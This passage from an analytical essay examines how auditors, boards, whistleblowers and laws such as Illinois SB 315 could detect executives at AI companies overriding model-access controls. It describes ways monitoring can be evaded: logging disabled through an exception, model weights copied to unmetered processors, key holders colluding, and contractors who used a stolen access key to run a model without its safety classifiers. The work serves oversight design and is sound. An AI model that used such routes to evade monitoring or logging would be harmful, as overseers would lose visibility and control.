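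It would also have to cover the right machines. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) distinguishes completeness (accounting for every processor that could do the prohibited work) from correctness (confirming that the known processors are doing what their owner declared). The meter in the example helps verify correctness for the machines it covers. If the executive had copied the weights to eight processors in another building, the meter would have recorded nothing unusual.

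### Searching everything, and deciding what matters

Auditors of model access have a large advantage because prompts and answers are text, so software can read all of them if the records exist. When Anthropic found that its biological-weapons classifiers had not been running on contractors' traffic for eleven months, it had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that people had sent during that time. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate testing. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

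That was a reasonable way to check on contractors, but an auditor checking on leaders would begin with the 757 transcripts from inside the company. The search was possible only because the raw transcripts still existed, and companies don't always search everything they keep. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents behind Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk all happened in a part of its systems where it sampled only 0.2 percent of activity, so any one conversation had a 1 in 500 chance of being reviewed.

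However, a single use of a model may be enough to cause harm. WorldCom's managers needed a new false entry every quarter, which gave auditors and colleagues five chances to notice. An executive who copies a model's weights only needs to do it once, and the company can't recall the copy the way it can correct false accounts. An annual review might come eleven months too late. More frequent reviews seem practical, since 85 flagged grants a year is fewer than two a week.

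There is also no agreed threshold of materiality, the size below which an auditor can reasonably ignore a problem. In financial audits it is an amount of money. Processor-hours are a bad substitute, because 64 hours with a weak model could be harmless while ten minutes with a very capable one might not be. The threshold would probably have to depend on which restriction the person bypassed. Any unapproved copy of the weights could count as material, and so could any period of unlogged use that nobody outside management had approved. A researcher's late paperwork would matter only if it became a habit. Someone other than the company's leaders should set the threshold before the audit starts. Otherwise, the leaders would know exactly how much unlogged use the auditor would overlook, much as HealthSouth's staff allegedly knew which false entries were too small to be questioned.

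### Internal audit

External auditors visit only occasionally, but internal auditors could read the flagged access grants every week. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose a team that reports to the board and covers access controls, logging, the protection of weights and controls on management override. The team's head would propose a plan of work for the board to approve. They expect audits of these controls to need fewer scarce AI specialists than tests of a model's behaviour, and to stay valid for longer because logging and access systems change more slowly than models.

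Researchers found little evidence that AI companies had this kind of testing in 2025. Companies hired outsiders to test particular models and obtained security certificates, but this work rarely covered how the company was governed or whether it followed its own safety framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to make their board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance about how they manage serious risks, but lets them choose who does the work.

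Independence is likely to be the weak point. Gomez and colleagues cite Schuett's warning that it may be hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies. WorldCom's internal auditors reported to Sullivan. They exposed the fraud in 2002, but an employee said the department had been wary of looking into Sullivan's area the year before. Outside specialists would be more independent, but the company would have to show them its most sensitive systems. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, with an employee in charge and specialists who see only what their task requires. That employee would still need protection from dismissal by the executives under review.

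A board also has to use its powers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, but The Next Web says the trust had not demanded one for the August 2026 report, which disclosed the eleven-month gap.

### Whistleblowing

Tips expose more known frauds than any other source, and a tip has also exposed misuse of a restricted model. In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic told the company that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological-weapons classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out, but its own monitoring had missed the problem for several weeks.

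Those were contractors, and reporting a chief executive takes more courage. The Information reports that California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act protect whistleblowers at AI companies. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that lobbied against laws with such protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their vested shares. It has since dropped that rule and updated its whistleblowing policy, following similar steps by Anthropic. In November 2025, Anthropic had told the Future of Life Institute that it expected to publish more about its own policy soon. When campaigners asked AI companies to publish their policies, one company that The Information does not name sent them a cease-and-desist letter.

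Legal protection for people who report wrongdoing may not cover every override. An executive's unlogged use of a model could break company policy without breaking any law, and an engineer who saw it might not know whether the protection applied. The company could reduce this doubt by promising in writing to protect anyone who reports a bypassed restriction, and by sending those reports directly to the board.

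For the most demanding audits, Brundage and colleagues also suggest bounties for people who disclose unaccounted computing. Rewards might tempt some employees to invent accusations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only after independent confirmation. They also doubt that incentives would work against an organisation that keeps its secrets within a small, loyal group. In the example, the director who approved the exception and whoever was on duty on those two nights might have something to report. If the chief product officer had administrator rights and used the model alone, there might be nobody to tip off the auditor, and the meter would be the only evidence.

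## What an auditor could attest about leaders and model access

After testing access grants, logs and processor-hours, an auditor writes a conclusion, and its wording determines how much evidence it needs. "The company restricts its leaders' access to its models" could mean that a restriction exists, that it worked in the cases the auditor tested, that no leader bypassed it during the year, or that no leader can bypass it. A company that can support only the weakest claim has an incentive to let readers assume the strongest.

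### Four claims and the evidence for them

Suppose the company with 12,000 access grants wants an opinion on its helpful-only model. The easiest claim to support is that the restriction exists. The auditor reads the policy, inspects the permission settings on a chosen day and has someone without permission try to run the model. The auditor should also check whose accounts the settings cover, because a rule that exempts executives still restricts everyone else. A defensible opinion would be:

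> In our opinion, on 31 December the company's systems let only accounts with current permission run the helpful-only model on the machines listed in Appendix A. This restriction applied to the accounts of all eleven executives named in Appendix B.

This opinion wouldn't cover any other day, or any machine missing from the appendix.

To claim that the restriction worked in practice, the auditor needs a sample of grants and the evidence behind each one. The opinion should not go beyond the sample:

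> We randomly selected 60 of the year's 12,000 recorded grants of access. In all 60, someone authorized to approve the grant did so before the access began.

As with journal entries, a random sample of 60 grants can show that faults are uncommon, but an executive may need only one improper grant.

The claim that no leader bypassed the restriction covers every route to the model on every day of the year. The auditor needs a list of those routes, the usage logs, compute accounting and interviews with the engineers. In the example, the auditor could not give a clean opinion even with all of this, because one exception had turned off logging for 19 days. The opinion would need a qualification:

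> Except for the 19 days described below, we found no use of the helpful-only model by the named executives or their assistants outside the terms of an approved grant. On those days an exception turned off logging, and 64 processor-hours remain unexplained. We express no conclusion about that period.

Even in the unqualified part, the auditor states only that they found no use, which is weaker than stating that there was none. Financial auditors have less difficulty here because they give an opinion on the accounts and do not certify that no executive overrode a control. They look for override because it could make the accounts wrong.

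An AI company could create something similar by publishing an annual statement listing every time its leaders or their assistants used a restricted model, why, and who approved it. In the example, the statement would start with the 22 grants to executives' and assistants' accounts. The auditor would then examine whether the statement was complete and accurate. Completeness would be just as hard to establish, but a leader who left something out would have made a false public statement as well as broken an internal rule.

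The claim that no leader *can* bypass the restriction is the hardest to support, since a single overlooked route makes it false. COSO treats override as a limit of internal control in general, so an auditor who ruled it out would be promising more than the usual framework allows. A defensible version would describe a particular lock and state its assumptions:

> In our opinion, as the system stood on 31 December, none of the named executives could have loaded the model weights stored at the two sites in Appendix A, even with the help of the staff who run the system. This opinion assumes that at least four of the five outside key holders would refuse an improper request, that nobody has changed the lock since that date, that the company cannot replace a key holder, and that no other copy of the weights exists.

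The assumption about collusion depends on the key holders deciding independently. If opening the lock takes two of the five keys, and each holder independently has a 2 percent chance of agreeing to an improper request, the chance that at least two agree is about 0.4 percent. But an executive with a convincing story about an emergency might persuade all five. If the company can replace two of them with loyal friends, the lock offers no protection, so the power to appoint key holders matters more than their number.

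The lock also needs maintenance, and a software update in January could add a way around it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. The auditor's opinion on the lock could lapse as soon as anyone changed its software without the auditor's review. To support the assumption about other copies of the model, the auditor would need records of how compute was used on every machine able to run it.

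These conditions make the opinion much weaker than "no leader can", but a board can check each one for itself, which it could not do with an assurance that stated no conditions.

### Forms of report

The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, sets attestation standards for work on subjects other than financial statements. The standards cover three main forms of engagement, one of which is an examination. The SOC 2 report that many technology companies already give their customers comes from a specialised kind of examination.

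| Form | What the accountant reports | Possible use for model access |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | An opinion, with reasonable assurance | Whether a restriction exists and worked over a period |
| Review | Whether the accountant knows of any material change the company's statement needs, with limited assurance | A published statement of leaders' access |
| Agreed-upon procedures | The steps taken and the results, with no opinion | Whether 20 trial sessions all appear in the log |
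| SOC 2 | An opinion on a service company's controls | Controls over the systems that customers use |

A review costs less than an examination because it relies mostly on questions and analysis. American standards do not allow accountants to review internal control or compliance with a law, presumably because a few questions can't support a conclusion about either. An AI company therefore could not get a limited review of its access controls under those standards, although an accountant might be able to review a factual statement of who had used a model. The international standard, ISAE 3000, allows limited assurance on a wider range of subjects.

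Agreed-upon procedures are probably the most honest form for an early attempt, because the auditor reports only the findings, such as that 18 of 20 trial sessions appeared in the log. But readers have to judge what the findings mean, and whoever agrees the procedures with the auditor can leave out the awkward ones. If the chief executive's office does this, the auditor may never look at the founder's administrator rights. An independent committee of the board would be a better client.

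In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant tests a company's controls against the AICPA's criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, and lists the accountant's tests and results. Both apply only to the system the company describes, and may leave out a cloud provider's controls on the assumption that they work. An AI company could have a clean SOC 2 report on the service it sells while its helpful-only models ran on a research cluster outside that system. Brundage and colleagues warn that, in security generally, a company may guard its public product well but leave weight storage and training systems comparatively exposed.

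SOC 2 deals with override mostly as a warning. The report's standard wording lists human error and the circumvention of controls as inherent limitations, and cautions against projecting its conclusions into the future. The criteria draw on COSO's framework, so the accountant considers whether the board is independent of management and whether the company has assessed the risk of fraud. The attestation standards also require the accountant to ask about known or suspected fraud. But they contain no requirement as specific as AS 2401's compulsory search for override, so an accountant could complete a SOC 2 examination without reading every permission granted to an executive's account.

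Accountants also collect written representations, letters in which management confirms that it has disclosed everything relevant, including any fraud it knows of. These letters supplement other evidence but cannot replace it. The chief executive and finance chief of WorldCom signed similar letters while withholding the ledger. Signatures are still worth collecting if each leader has to sign a specific statement, such as "I did not use the helpful-only model this year, or ask anyone to use it for me." A leader who bypassed the restriction would have to lie in writing or refuse to sign, and the auditor would know from a refusal where to look. The engineers who can turn off logging should sign their own statements, since they might be less willing to lie than an executive who ordered them to turn it off.

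### AI Assurance Levels

Accountants designed these forms for companies in general. For AI companies, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. At higher levels, auditors see more, stay longer and rely less on the company's word. The costs are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

| Level | Cost | Auditors can detect | Auditors may miss | Readiness |
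|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment | Available in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | $1 million or more | Negligence, cherry-picked test results and basic security failures | Long-running concealment, undisclosed systems and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
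| AAL-3, high | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, and major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden jobs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The two dates for the higher levels depend on significant investment beginning soon after the proposal.

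An AAL-1 audit lasts from a few weeks to a few months, and its auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, auditors spend months gathering their own evidence from samples of training logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, and interviews across several departments. They still assume that the areas they sample are typical and that nobody at the company is deceiving them. According to the paper, audits at these two levels are less likely to detect fraud than honest mistakes. Both levels therefore come close to assuming that no executive is hiding an override.

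Yet Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Under that plan, many AI companies' first audits would be poorly suited to catching leaders who override controls. They would still have some value, since an AAL-2 auditor might find that staff routinely ignore the approval rules, a weakness that an executive could exploit.

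AAL-3 would be a large improvement because auditors would review safety exceptions as they happened. In the example, they might have asked about the investor demonstration that same week, while the exception was still in effect, instead of finding it at the end of the year. They would also have continuous access to internal communications about safety and security, and someone other than the company would have to pay them. But AAL-3 depends on working monitoring and at least one honest, competent auditor. The monitoring would fail if an executive had logging turned off.

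At AAL-4, several independently chosen teams would inspect sites at short notice, check tamper-evident logs, destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering, and try to defeat the verification system. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at this level to quickly detect important violations, including small hidden jobs and systems with the safeguards removed, before they cause significant harm. They expect this even if the company has ample resources and wants to cheat.

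That promise is more believable for a training run, which needs many processors for a long time, than for one executive using an unrestricted model for an evening. If every processor can run only approved software that writes to a tamper-evident log, a leader would find it very hard to run an unlogged session on them. The auditors would still have to know about all the processors and react within hours if a leader began copying the model's weights.

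The cost estimate of several million dollars a year also looks low for continuous work by several teams, although the authors stress that their estimates are very uncertain. They called AAL-4 infeasible in January 2026 and acknowledge that no verification system gives absolute guarantees. If they are right about what an AAL-4 audit could eventually do, it might support the conditional opinion about the lock, but it wouldn't justify an unqualified statement that no leader can bypass the restrictions.

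### The White House accord

Several large AI companies are about to hire auditors anyway. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

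1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends).
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies have since agreed dates with the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are each to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim for the board committee to have met. No deadline applies to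 the auditors' work itself.

An auditor needs criteria to attest against, but the companies may hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards exist. An auditor could use that month to object to weak standards. However, if it helps write them, it will later be judging its own work.

Mascellino mentions no limit on what a company's staff or executives may do with a model. The first layer's controls address risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and models that break into other systems without anyone intending it. These controls all concern the model's behaviour, but an executive can misuse a model that behaves exactly as its developer intends. The board committee is the most promising part of the accord for catching override, because auditors who report to it don't have to go through the chief executive. The committee could ask them to examine leaders' access, but nothing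 in the accord, as Mascellino describes it, requires it to.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

Audit firms have pointed out gaps in the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Another auditor makes a similar case in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The accounting firm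 EY has published advice for directors, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026).

All three come from interested parties. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited assessors, and EY sells both audits and advice. Desai's complaint is still correct, because a commitment to hire an "auditor" means little if anyone can be one. But an interested party is less likely to mention that even a qualified, independent auditor may have little chance of catching an executive who overrides controls.

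Desai also points to a new joint service from AICPA and AIUC, which combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The service may well give customers better information about the agents they buy. But as Desai describes it, the tests are for the agents and would not reveal whether a founder had used an unlogged model.

### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois has gone further and made audits compulsory. The state's legislature passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it in July 2026. From 2028, the law requires companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that the comparable laws in California and New York do not require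 such audits.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. An auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary and report whether the company has substantially complied. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

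The act comes closer than the accord to covering executives. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties", and a chief executive is an internal party. But the clause does not mention *using* a model, so it would not cover an executive who ran the helpful-only version on the company's own machines. It also covers only "unauthorized" changes or transfers, and leaders may be the people who decide what the company authorises.

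Another clause requires the framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use, but the act's definition of that risk covers misuse by executives poorly. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". An executive who personally directed a model's cyberattack could argue that the attack had human oversight and so fell outside the definition. The reporting rules have a similar gap, because unauthorised access to the weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The regulator might therefore never learn of a leader's secret copy.

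The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including how it designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for them. This part of the act does not require the auditor to consider whether those staff could bypass the controls. The audit must be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards", and in a financial audit those standards treat override as a risk at every company. But accountants wrote them for financial statements, so it is unclear whether an Illinois auditor would have to treat override the same way when auditing model access.

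A company could close much of this gap voluntarily by stating in its framework that no executive may use a helpful-only model without the board's approval. The auditor would then have a specific rule to test. The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith, so hiding an override could break state law, but this also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less in its framework.

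Companies have other reasons to want a narrow audit. Cooley, which advises technology companies, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It suggests considering the role of legal privilege. The act also lets a company choose a different auditor each year, and in finance, auditors who expose a fraud often lose the client.

### Whether a limited attestation gives false comfort

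An opinion with several conditions could do harm if people remember only that the company passed. Desai, who has an interest in selling broader audits, warns that customers may mistake a narrow finding for an endorsement of the whole system. Boards could make the same mistake. If a board's own questions would expose 20 percent of overrides and an auditor would independently expose 10 percent, together they would expose 28 percent. But if the board stops asking questions because it has a clean report, the figure falls to 10 percent, half of what the board would have exposed alone. The clean report would itself be little evidence, as the calculation with Bayes' rule showed. An executive could even use it to reassure an engineer who doubted a request.

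An attestation can make override harder even when the auditor is unlikely to detect it. An executive who wants an unlogged copy of a model may already need an administrator's help. If an auditor checks an annual statement of leaders' access, the executive also needs someone to leave the copy off the statement, someone to explain the missing processor-hours, and perhaps several people to sign false representations. Any of them might refuse, as WorldCom's controller eventually refused to invent documents for the internal auditors.

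This benefit depends on the executive needing other people's help. A founder with administrator rights may be able to act alone, and the attestation would then only require one more lie. If AI agents take over granting access and preparing the access statement, an executive who controls their instructions will also have fewer colleagues to persuade.

The auditor could therefore report how many people's help a leader would need to override the controls. An auditor can investigate a claim such as "An executive would need the help of at least three people, one of whom the company does not employ" by tracing every known route to the model. The board can compare the number from one year to the next, and readers are less likely to mistake it for a guarantee. If the number is zero, a limited attestation is likely to do more harm than good unless the report makes that number prominent. If it is three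 or four, and the board continues its own checks, the attestation is probably worth having even though the auditor might miss an override.
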